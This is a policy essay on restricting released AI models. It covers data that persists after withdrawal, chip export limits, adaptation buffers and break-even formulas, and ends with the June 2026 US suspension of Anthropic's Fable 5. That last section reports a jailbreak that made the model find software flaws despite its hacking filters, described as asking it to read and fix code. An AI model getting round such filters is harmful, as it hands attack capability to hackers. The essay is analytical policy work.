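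### Withdrawn datasets and models

The evidence about digital files is better. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) followed two image datasets after their creators withdrew them in April 2019. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M was for training face recognition, and DukeMTMC was for tracking people across several cameras. Critics had objected to how the creators gathered the images and how other researchers used them.

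Both collections had "runaway data". The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available from two other sites. Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC, but two datasets derived from it still contained its images. They also found 20 software repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, so a user could benefit from the faces without downloading them.

Researchers kept using this material. In a sample of about a fifth of the relevant papers, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives in papers published in 2020, and 73 uses of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. If the sample was representative, the totals were about 270 and 365. These are minimum figures, because there is no systematic way to find every derivative. According to a blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, at least 116 of 135 papers that used DukeMTMC or its derivatives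 did so through a derivative. The post describes the removal as "only a cosmetic response". If a regulator removed an open-weight model but ignored its fine-tuned versions, people could likewise keep using the model through those versions.

Despite those numbers, withdrawal may have prevented some use of the datasets, because nobody knows how many papers would have used them otherwise. Peng and colleagues think people kept using the datasets partly because the creators never clearly told them to stop. Microsoft replaced the dataset's website with filler text and explained that "the research challenge is over". Many of the researchers who carried on may not have realised that anyone objected. Clear notices, and journals that refused papers using the data, would probably have influenced these researchers more, but such measures would have less influence on a terrorist.

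Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects on the software site GitHub that used it in December 2022, compared with the 21 repositories Peng and colleagues had identified. But the two counts used different search methods, so some of the drop may not be real.

The company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the public had been able to download it for almost two years. In December 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel reported child abuse images in the data used to train such generators. He later called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce such material. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway took this older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion off Hugging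 Face in August 2024. Stanford had identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit images. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of models and code it no longer actively maintained, so it gave users no warning about the danger.

Volunteers can also undo a removal quite quickly. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that volunteers uploaded copies of models that the site Civitai had deleted to Hugging Face, and built a separate website to help people find them. A user could enter a deleted model's name, old link or digital fingerprint and get a link to the new copy. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find these models, so the removal was still an obstacle, but only for people who didn't know about the website.

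### Friction, support and updates

Making copies harder to find is still worth something, because some people give up easily. The question is how dangerous those people were. Imagine 80 casual would-be attackers who each have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and 20 determined ones who each have a 5 per cent chance. The expected number of disasters is

80 × 0.001 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.08.

Suppose that removing a model from the main sites stops 60 of the casual attackers and one determined attacker. The removal would stop 61 per cent of the attackers but prevent only 0.11 expected disasters, about 10 per cent of the expected total. Officials who measured success by the fall in downloads would greatly overestimate how much harm they had prevented. The gap between the two percentages would be smaller for harms that casual attackers can easily cause, such as making sexual images of classmates.

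Authorities and companies can also deny support to people who keep a copy. Cloud companies can refuse to host the model, which is a serious obstacle if it needs about 20 data-centre chips to run, as Kimi K3 does. Programmers can stop maintaining the software that makes the model easy to use, though other people may maintain it instead. Neither measure would stop a state or a rich criminal group.

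A lack of updates limits a model more in hacking than in biology. An old model's training data doesn't cover newer software, and defenders keep fixing the flaws it does cover. An attacker can make up for some of this by giving the model current documents or fine-tuning it. In biology, a laboratory method that works this year will probably work in ten years, so an old copy may stay just as useful to someone who wants to make a known pathogen. It could become more dangerous as laboratory equipment gets cheaper.

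### Slowing the next models

Slowing the development of successors can limit how much worse the problem becomes. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department announced a rule partly meant to slow Chinese developers. Chinese companies cannot freely import advanced American chips, but some have trained models on them by renting time in data centres abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the rule requires data centres and chip exporters to check who owns or controls their customers. It also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.

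The rule took effect on 19 November. It applies to computing arrangements above roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. VOA adds that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will consider requests case by case.

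A rough calculation shows what the threshold can and cannot do. In training, an H100 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 750 of them would perform about 2.6 × 10^22 a day. The largest Chinese training runs so far have used about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would take this many chips

(2 × 10^25) ÷ (2.6 × 10^22) ≈ 770 days.

A developer limited to 750 chips would therefore struggle to train a competitive flagship model. But someone could run more than 30 copies of Kimi K3 on that many chips, so the rule would do very little to prevent misuse of models already released.

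Two Chinese developers of open-weight models, Z.ai and Moonshot, may be slowing down. Reuters, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies, reported that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so. One source said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases, but reportedly expects a gap of 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

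The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters reported this, so it can't explain most of the delay by then. The sources also blamed measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against distillation. In September Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns. Moonshot has denied that distillation accounts for K3's performance. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that measures against distillation would affect intermediate releases sooner, while limits on computing would mainly affect the large training runs behind new flagship models.

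Both companies have ways to adapt. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in late November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. One source said the company had also begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to use. Chan expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the change could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. That would resemble the methamphetamine market after 1995, where a large early effect wore off as suppliers adjusted.

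A delay at two companies also has limited value, because an attacker needs only one good open-weight model. If Moonshot's next model comes six months late but DeepSeek releases an equally dangerous one on time, the delay barely affects attackers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have worked with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs close to the level of leading Western developers.

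### Buying time for defences

If a restriction only delays the spread of a dangerous capability, much of its value depends on what people do during the delay. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer. It begins when the leading models show what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when cheap, widely available models have the same capabilities.

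Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, doubts that governments could indefinitely prevent the spread of dangerous AI systems. They can track the most advanced models, because those need enormous computing clusters. But terrorists would need only a model with a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice make smallpox, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first officials could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

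*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for the falling cost of training AI models. The computing needed to train GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would therefore affect more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps private citizens.

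Toner still supports limited efforts to delay the spread, along with better forecasts of dangerous capabilities, because both lengthen the buffer. To estimate the value of a delay, suppose a capability would cause 100 deaths a year once it was widespread, defences that take a year to build would halve that number, and a restriction would delay the spread by six months. The table gives the expected deaths over the first 18 months, after which all three cases are the same.

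| | Expected deaths in 18 months |
|---|---|
| No delay, and defenders start at once | 125 |
| Six-month delay, and defenders start at once | 75 |
| Six-month delay, but defenders wait until the capability has spread | 100 |

The delay saves 50 lives if defenders use the time and 25 if they don't.

Bernardi and colleagues sort the possible defences by the point at which they interrupt an attack. Some make harmful use harder or more costly to attempt, some stop an attempt from succeeding, and others limit the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these could mean better detection of intruders, AI tools that find and patch flaws, and backup power for hospitals with a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid. The measures multiply. If each reduced its own stage by 20 per cent, the remaining harm would be

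0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 per cent

of the original. None of them requires anyone to retrieve a copy of a model. Bernardi and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a company makes a system available gradually so that defenders have time to prepare.

A buffer can be too short, since open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, while a small hospital may need years to replace its old equipment. Toner admits the strategy may fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive together, and that someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She wrote that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to helping with this. The disappointing results in the laboratory trial suggest that this buffer may last longer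 than she feared, though the models in that trial are now more than a year old.

### The case for resilience first

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan expect less from delay. They estimate that restricting AI models can gain a few months at most, and argue that governments should give priority to resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Trying to gain more time would mean controlling open-weight models and even access to capable hosted ones, which would involve growing power over what people may publish. A defence that relies on one chokepoint could also fail after a single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train, and the damage would be greater if nobody had built other defences.

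Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by improving their browsers and operating systems, issuing patches faster and paying people who reported flaws, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Programs that find flaws automatically, at a scale no human could match, have been free to download for years, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the transition was painful and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run.

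This history is less reassuring about pandemics, because a software company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack depends on many later steps, which governments can guard without controlling AI. Governments can have companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and pay trusted experts to look for gaps by attempting such work. Nageswaran, who worries much more than they do about open models, also wants to guard the physical steps.

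Governments have been slow to do any of this. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the problem and blame the number of people in the US system who can block a decision. One agency can order a few companies to hold back a model, but protecting thousands of schools, hospitals and power companies takes money and cooperation from many. Kapoor and Narayanan think this is why restrictions look so attractive. But if the normal process takes years and models improve every few months, a government that rejects delay may find attackers ready before its defences are.

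Toner's position is close to theirs, since all three accept short delays and want most of the effort to go into defence. They differ mainly over how much to rely on the delay while that work is unfinished. A restriction can also hinder defence, by persuading officials that they have dealt with the danger or by keeping a useful tool from a hospital that needs it for its own security. A proposal to restrict a model for six months should therefore specify which defences will be ready by the end, who will pay for them, and which defenders will keep access to the model.

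## Weighing the harm prevented against the benefits lost

A restriction that prevents deaths can still be a mistake if people lose too much because of it, so we need to know what they would lose before we can judge it.

### The benefits at stake

Technology companies listed many of these benefits in a July 2026 open letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the text and the signatories, who numbered more than 270 by 3 August and included Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. They argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and that competition among developers, cloud companies and chipmakers then lowers costs for everyone. They add that customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, and avoid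 depending on a single supplier.

Depending on a single supplier is more worrying when the supplier is foreign. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* argues that open-weight models prevent one government from switching off another country's AI overnight, and let smaller laboratories and countries build "without renting from a foreign gatekeeper". An Indian start-up can do very little if the US or Chinese government restricts a hosted model, but nobody can take away weights it has already downloaded.

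The signatories also say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face is a good example, since it used open-weight models to investigate the break-in it suffered. The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that altered copies are hard to trace.

A restriction may do the most harm in medicine. A model that can answer detailed questions about viruses might help someone develop a vaccine. Suppose that withdrawing it delayed a treatment by a year, and that the treatment would save 1,000 lives a year. In the earlier pandemic example, withdrawing one model prevented 200 expected deaths a year, so in that year the restriction would lead to five times as many deaths as it prevented. The numbers are invented, but they show that lives can be at stake on both sides of the choice. Letting vetted researchers keep access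 would avoid most of the delay, as long as small laboratories could pass the vetting.

Many of the people making these arguments have money at stake. The Hindustan Times editorial points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are many small developers, and that Anthropic's preferred policies favour companies that already own a lot of computing power. Anthropic did not sign the letter. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of using safety to protect its business. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false.

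### Attack and defence in biology

Dario Amodei answered the letter three days later on Anthropic's website. He agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says Anthropic has never advocated banning open-weight models. But he disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

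His main example is biology. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Giving defenders the same model would not help them much if the slow part is testing a vaccine on people and manufacturing enough of it.

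The signatories may still be right about hacking, where defenders can patch flaws quickly, and Amodei may be right about viruses. Neither side has proved its claim. Amodei presents his as a worry and wants tests before release to settle the question. The laboratory trial with novices suggests that mid-2025 models had not made weapons quick to produce.

If both are right, a provider could block dangerous questions about pathogens on a hosted model and leave its security functions alone, which would give most defenders what they want. This compromise isn't possible with an open-weight model.

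### Concentration of power

Restrictions can also make a few organisations too powerful. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argues against proposals to license the development of advanced models. He reasons that nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe for every use, just as nobody can make a computer that cannot be used for blackmail, so a regulator who wants a guarantee of safety must keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a narrow service.

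People inside the companies would still have the full model, which Howard thinks is much more powerful than any service based on it. Everyone else who wanted power would try to steal a copy, bribe someone for one, or spend the money to train their own. Large companies, governments and organised criminals would probably end up with the best AI, and the law-abiding public would not. Howard would regulate harmful uses instead, and secure sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. He expects society to be safer when many experts can use the full technology to look for threats, because most people want to protect others.

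This is a serious objection to licensing and to a general ban on open weights, but a much weaker one to a filter on pathogen questions. A company gains little power over its customers if it can ask how to make a virus and they can't. Howard's point that most people are well-meaning is more reassuring about hacking than about biology, where thousands of honest experts may not be able to stop a virus that one person has released. Howard also wrote that "we have time", which is harder to believe after Claude Mythos Preview took over whole simulated networks.

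### What AI is worth to its users

Most people pay little or nothing for AI, so sales figures capture only part of its value. Economists try to measure the rest as consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month for money. Each person received one random offer between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted at each price to estimate the average compensation users would need.

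The average was $98 a month in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. With about 115 million adult users in March, the yearly total was

$124.50 × 115.3 million × 12 ≈ $172 billion.

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total value of generative AI at $183 billion in July 2026. The total had risen since March although the value per user had fallen slightly, so the increase came from new users.

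The typical user values AI far less than the average suggests. In March, half of users would have given it up for a month for about $11, while 12 per cent refused even $500. A ban on all AI tools would therefore be a small nuisance for many people and a severe loss for some. The researchers count no valuation above $500, which probably makes their total too low. They also warn that giving up AI for a year might bother people more than twelve times as much as giving it up for a month. But the answers are hypothetical, and the total leaves out any harm AI does to others.

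Firms' gains are harder to measure. A company whose programmers write twice as much code has not necessarily produced twice as much useful software, so output is better evidence than activity. An earlier version of Imas's review, *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, found that gains in studies of individual tasks were not yet visible in national productivity statistics. Those statistics were later revised sharply upward, and in a March 2026 update Imas reports signs of AI gains in them but cautions that the evidence is not conclusive. Economists still disagree about how large the gains will be. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) quotes Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that it is difficult to arrive at very large gains for the whole economy, and Erik Brynjolfsson, who sees the potential for massive ones.

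### What one system adds

None of these figures measures what people would lose if a government restricted one model. The survey asked about losing every AI tool at once, but someone who loses one chatbot can usually open another. Users already had 2.6 products on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it significantly more. They suggest that this may reflect how easily the average user can replace one tool with another.

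Suppose a model has 20 million users and each would have to be paid $5 a month to switch to the next best one. Withdrawing the model would then cost users $1.2 billion a year. If we instead used the value they place on all AI tools, $124.50 a month, we would get nearly $30 billion a year, about 25 times too much.

The average loss can understate the loss to people with no good substitute, such as a laboratory that needs one model's unusual skill in chemistry. Companies may also have to rewrite and retest software built on the withdrawn model. If the restriction covers every comparable model, users can't switch to another one, and they lose nearly the full value. A government with power over all the models can therefore do more damage as well as prevent more harm.

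### A break-even formula

Let *p* be the yearly chance of a disaster from the system, *f* the share of that risk a restriction would remove, *L* the loss from a disaster, and *C* the benefits that people would lose each year. The restriction is worthwhile if *p* × *f* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the break-even chance is

*p* = *C* / (*f* × *L*).

The inputs below are illustrative. *L* is $10 trillion, roughly the value of a million lives at $10 million each. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) treats $10 million as a typical American figure for the value of a life. The $50 billion loss is a little over a quarter of the July 2026 consumer surplus, so it would suit a restriction on a very popular system with poor substitutes.

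| Restriction | Benefits lost each year (*C*) | Share of risk removed (*f*) | Pays if the yearly chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the system | $50 billion | 0.2 | 2.5% |
| Withdrawal when most attackers have copies or substitutes | $50 billion | 0.02 | 25% |
| Narrow block on one dangerous function | $1 billion | 0.2 | 0.05% |

A chance of 2.5 per cent a year means about one disaster every 40 years, while 0.05 per cent means one every 2,000 years. Nobody can estimate *p* precisely, but using the formula only requires judging whether it is above or below the threshold. Someone who thinks the chance is between 0.1 and 1 per cent can support the narrow block and reject both withdrawals.

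The formula can also compare a withdrawal with the milder block. Suppose withdrawal removed 30 per cent of the risk and the block removed 20 per cent. Compared with doing nothing, withdrawal would break even if the chance of disaster were about 1.7 per cent. But choosing it over the block means losing another $49 billion in benefits to remove another 10 per cent of the original risk, which is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is above 4.9 per cent.

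### The symmetry argument

The judge in the Highland Park case pointed out that if criminals can find substitutes, so can honest people. A good substitute can therefore reduce both the harm a restriction prevents and the benefit it takes away.

A hypothetical hosted model would give its honest users $20 billion of value a year if nothing could replace it. The table shows what happens when the best substitute gives honest users some fraction of that value and attackers some fraction of their former chance of success. *L* is still $10 trillion.

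| Substitute's value to honest users | Substitute's value to attackers | Yearly loss | Share of risk removed | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | $2 billion | 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 50% | $10 billion | 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 50% | $2 billion | 50% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 90% | $10 billion | 10% | 1% |

If the substitute works equally well for attackers and honest users, its quality doesn't affect the break-even chance. The substitute counts against the restriction only if it works better for attackers, which would raise the break-even chance to 1 per cent in this example.

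The difference is reversed for some systems. Kimi K3, for example, trails the leading American models by more in hacking than in general ability, so an office worker who switched to it would lose less than a hacker would. But this comparison ignores K3's weak safeguards, which may already make it the better choice for some hackers.

The symmetry also fails when people already have copies. If a government bans an open-weight model, honest companies will delete it, but attackers will keep their copies. Suppose 70 per cent of the danger comes from these attackers. If the substitute is 90 per cent as good for both groups, the restriction now removes only 3 per cent of the risk, while honest users still lose $2 billion. The break-even chance rises from 0.2 to about 0.7 per cent.

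Substitutes reduce the benefits lost as well as the harm prevented, which is a good reply to people who exaggerate the lost benefits. But it can't justify a restriction that prevents no harm. If another system were a perfect substitute for everyone, the restriction would prevent none, and companies would still have to pay to move their software.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g* each year, but each year of using it carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

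*δ* × *v* ≤ *g*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If AI raises growth to 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk, the left side is 6 per cent and society should use it. If the risk is 2 per cent, the left side is 12 per cent and society should stop at once. Jones says he made up these risks to illustrate the choice.

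As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year and *γ* equal to 1, society should keep using AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* equal to 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57 per cent higher and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

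Jones also considers a single gamble in which everyone either dies at once or enjoys the benefits. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With *γ* at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. Longer lives justify a much larger risk. Jones explains that a lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction are "in the same units", since both mean fewer deaths. His results therefore support the medical objection to restriction more than the objection that companies would lose cheap software.

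Jones's model also helps explain why people disagree. Poorer people gain more from each extra dollar, so they may reasonably accept a risk that richer people would refuse. But Jones compares using advanced AI with not using it at all. Restricting one released AI system usually sacrifices far less growth and removes far less danger, so his percentages shouldn't be used as thresholds for that decision. He also leaves out safety research, which could make it better to wait. He treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, which would make the acceptable risks smaller.

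### Adopting a technology while learning about it

Waiting is central to the model of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector of their economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. In simplified form, a sector should adopt the new technology if

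yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss.

Here *μ* is the current estimate of the probability that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is going to happen, *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and the loss is the long-run cost of being unable to do so. If *μ* is 20 per cent, *λ* is 10 per cent and *η* is 50 per cent, their product is 1 per cent. With a loss of $10 trillion, the sector should then adopt only if it gains more than $100 billion a year. If *η* were 10 per cent, that threshold would fall to $20 billion.

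A disaster seems less likely with each year that passes without one, but the estimate changes slowly. With these numbers, *μ* falls from 20 to about 13 per cent after five such years. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that society should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up once it is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

They also find, surprisingly, that a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly if the damage from a disaster is large and grows with the technology's abilities. Faster improvement increases the potential harm, and when most of the benefits lie in a much richer future, a short delay now reduces the total benefit only slightly.

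Companies will adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the harm. The best remedy in the model is a different tax for each sector. If that isn't feasible, a government can still help by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Blocking pathogen questions follows the same logic, since it restricts only the most dangerous use.

The model is too optimistic about pandemics because it assumes that a sector that can switch back does so as soon as disaster strikes and suffers no further damage. A provider can switch off a hosted AI system in minutes, but that won't contain a virus that the system has already helped someone release. For this danger, *η* should be close to 1 even when the AI system is hosted.

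Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same pace no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, let society learn by using the technology as well as by waiting. In their model, a company may care less than the public about harm, may know more than the government, and can expand a technology but never shrink it. They prove that the government gets the best guaranteed result by limiting how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusting that limit as evidence arrives. Among the rules with that guarantee, this is the only one the government would never have a reason to abandon later.

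Such a limit comes too late to affect the first expansion of a system already in wide use, but it could still apply to the next one, for example when a provider wants to let a chatbot control laboratory equipment. It also takes nothing away from existing users, so it avoids much of the loss that makes withdrawal hard to justify.

### When the stakes swamp every cost

The break-even formula gives strange answers if *L* is large enough. If a disaster killed all eight billion people and we valued each life at $10 million, the loss would be $80,000 trillion. A restriction that cost $50 billion a year and removed a fifth of the risk would then be worthwhile if the annual chance of extinction were above about three in a million. No test or safety record could show that the chance was lower than that. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further, until the formula justified restricting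 almost anything that anyone could connect with extinction.

Opponents of restriction can use the same reasoning. They could say that the restriction has a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a discovery that would save humanity, and nobody could disprove that either. If either side can win by naming a large enough stake, the calculation doesn't help anyone decide. A decision-maker can avoid this by setting *L* at the size of harm for which there is evidence of a specific route, and by requiring equally good evidence of the losses from restriction. This may neglect a real but poorly understood danger of extinction, which is a good reason to fund research into it.

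### Who bears the losses

The total loss also doesn't show who bears it. If a narrow block costs $1 billion a year and the loss is spread evenly over 115 million users, each loses less than $9. If the same loss falls on 500 small companies, each loses $2 million, and many may close. The formula gives the same result in both cases, but a government could reasonably compensate the companies or give them time to adapt.

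Measuring losses in money also gives more weight to the rich. A poor student may need AI more than a wealthy professional, but would accept a smaller payment to give it up because the money matters more to the student. A regulator that relied on these payments would underestimate what poorer users lose. The same problem affects the value assigned to lives, since the $10 million figure comes from a rich country. Using a lower figure for people in poorer countries would make a pandemic there look less serious, which is hard to defend.

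Poorer countries have interests on both sides. They could lose affordable AI because of a restriction, but a pandemic could reach them too, and they had no part in deciding either to release the model or to restrict it.

### Controls that create their own dangers

Some restrictions could themselves cause a disaster. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, the blogger thedavidsj criticises people who present slowing AI down as a choice between a huge risk and a harmless delay. Strict control of the world's computing power would give great power to whoever ran it, and a leader could use that power to make an authoritarian government permanent. The blogger thinks the result could be worse than extinction, because it could involve vast suffering.

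Supporters of such controls often compare AI chips with uranium. The blogger, who reports having advised the US government on chip exports, replies that officials can control uranium without watching everyone who uses electricity, but cannot control AI chips as tightly without intruding on the people and companies that use them. The blogger still accepts some export controls and some rules that make sellers identify their customers, but objects to severe controls whose dangers nobody has counted.

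The formula can include those dangers. Let *h* be the yearly chance that a restriction itself leads to a disaster, and *M* the loss from that disaster. The restriction is worthwhile only if

*p* × *f* × *L* > *C* + *h* × *M*.

Suppose *p* is 3 per cent, *f* is 0.2, and both disasters would cost $10 trillion. Each year, the restriction prevents $60 billion of expected harm and costs users $50 billion. It is worthwhile if *h* is zero, but not if *h* is above 0.1 per cent a year.

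Estimating *h* is at least as hard as estimating *p*, and people tend to notice whichever danger they already fear. But some restrictions clearly carry less of this danger than others. A filter on pathogen questions gives a government almost no new power over its citizens, while worldwide monitoring of computing could give it a great deal. Courts, published reasons and expiry dates would make that power harder to abuse, though a government that wanted to stay in office permanently might ignore them.

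## A worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take two of its models off the market. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes this as apparently the first time it had forced a commercial AI product offline. Both sides gave their reasons publicly, which is enough to test the order against the seven questions. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so the case offers little evidence about withdrawing a system that people have depended on for years.

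### What happened

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters meant to block advanced hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its filters. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of the companies that host its models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) summarises. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the think tank CNAS, officials also heard of jailbreaks by researchers at several other companies.

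At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it would need a licence to give either model to any "foreign person", even one of its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Talks with officials followed almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, 19 days after it was suspended.

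### The government's case

Lutnick wrote of an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He offered no evidence of this risk. Bloomberg's reporters, who saw the letter, found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

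David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave a fuller explanation on social media the next day. The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix* quotes him as saying that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration had asked Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused". According to Sacks, the partner and the government both thought the jailbreak was serious, and the government had acted reluctantly and hoped to lift the control quickly.

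His best argument was that Anthropic could not consistently promote Mythos as something close to a cyberweapon and call a failure of the guardrails minor. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. Fable 5 is the same model with filters added, so its safety depends heavily on them.

Other officials complained about Anthropic's conduct. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that one blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weaknesses for damaging the government's trust. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, some also objected that Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government had set up a clearinghouse that could have approved it, although that scheme was supposed to be voluntary. *US saw risk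 of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Both accounts could be true if one part of the government approved the release and another expected to be asked.

### Anthropic's case

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor, known flaws. The company objected to recalling a widely deployed product over such a finding, and warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release.

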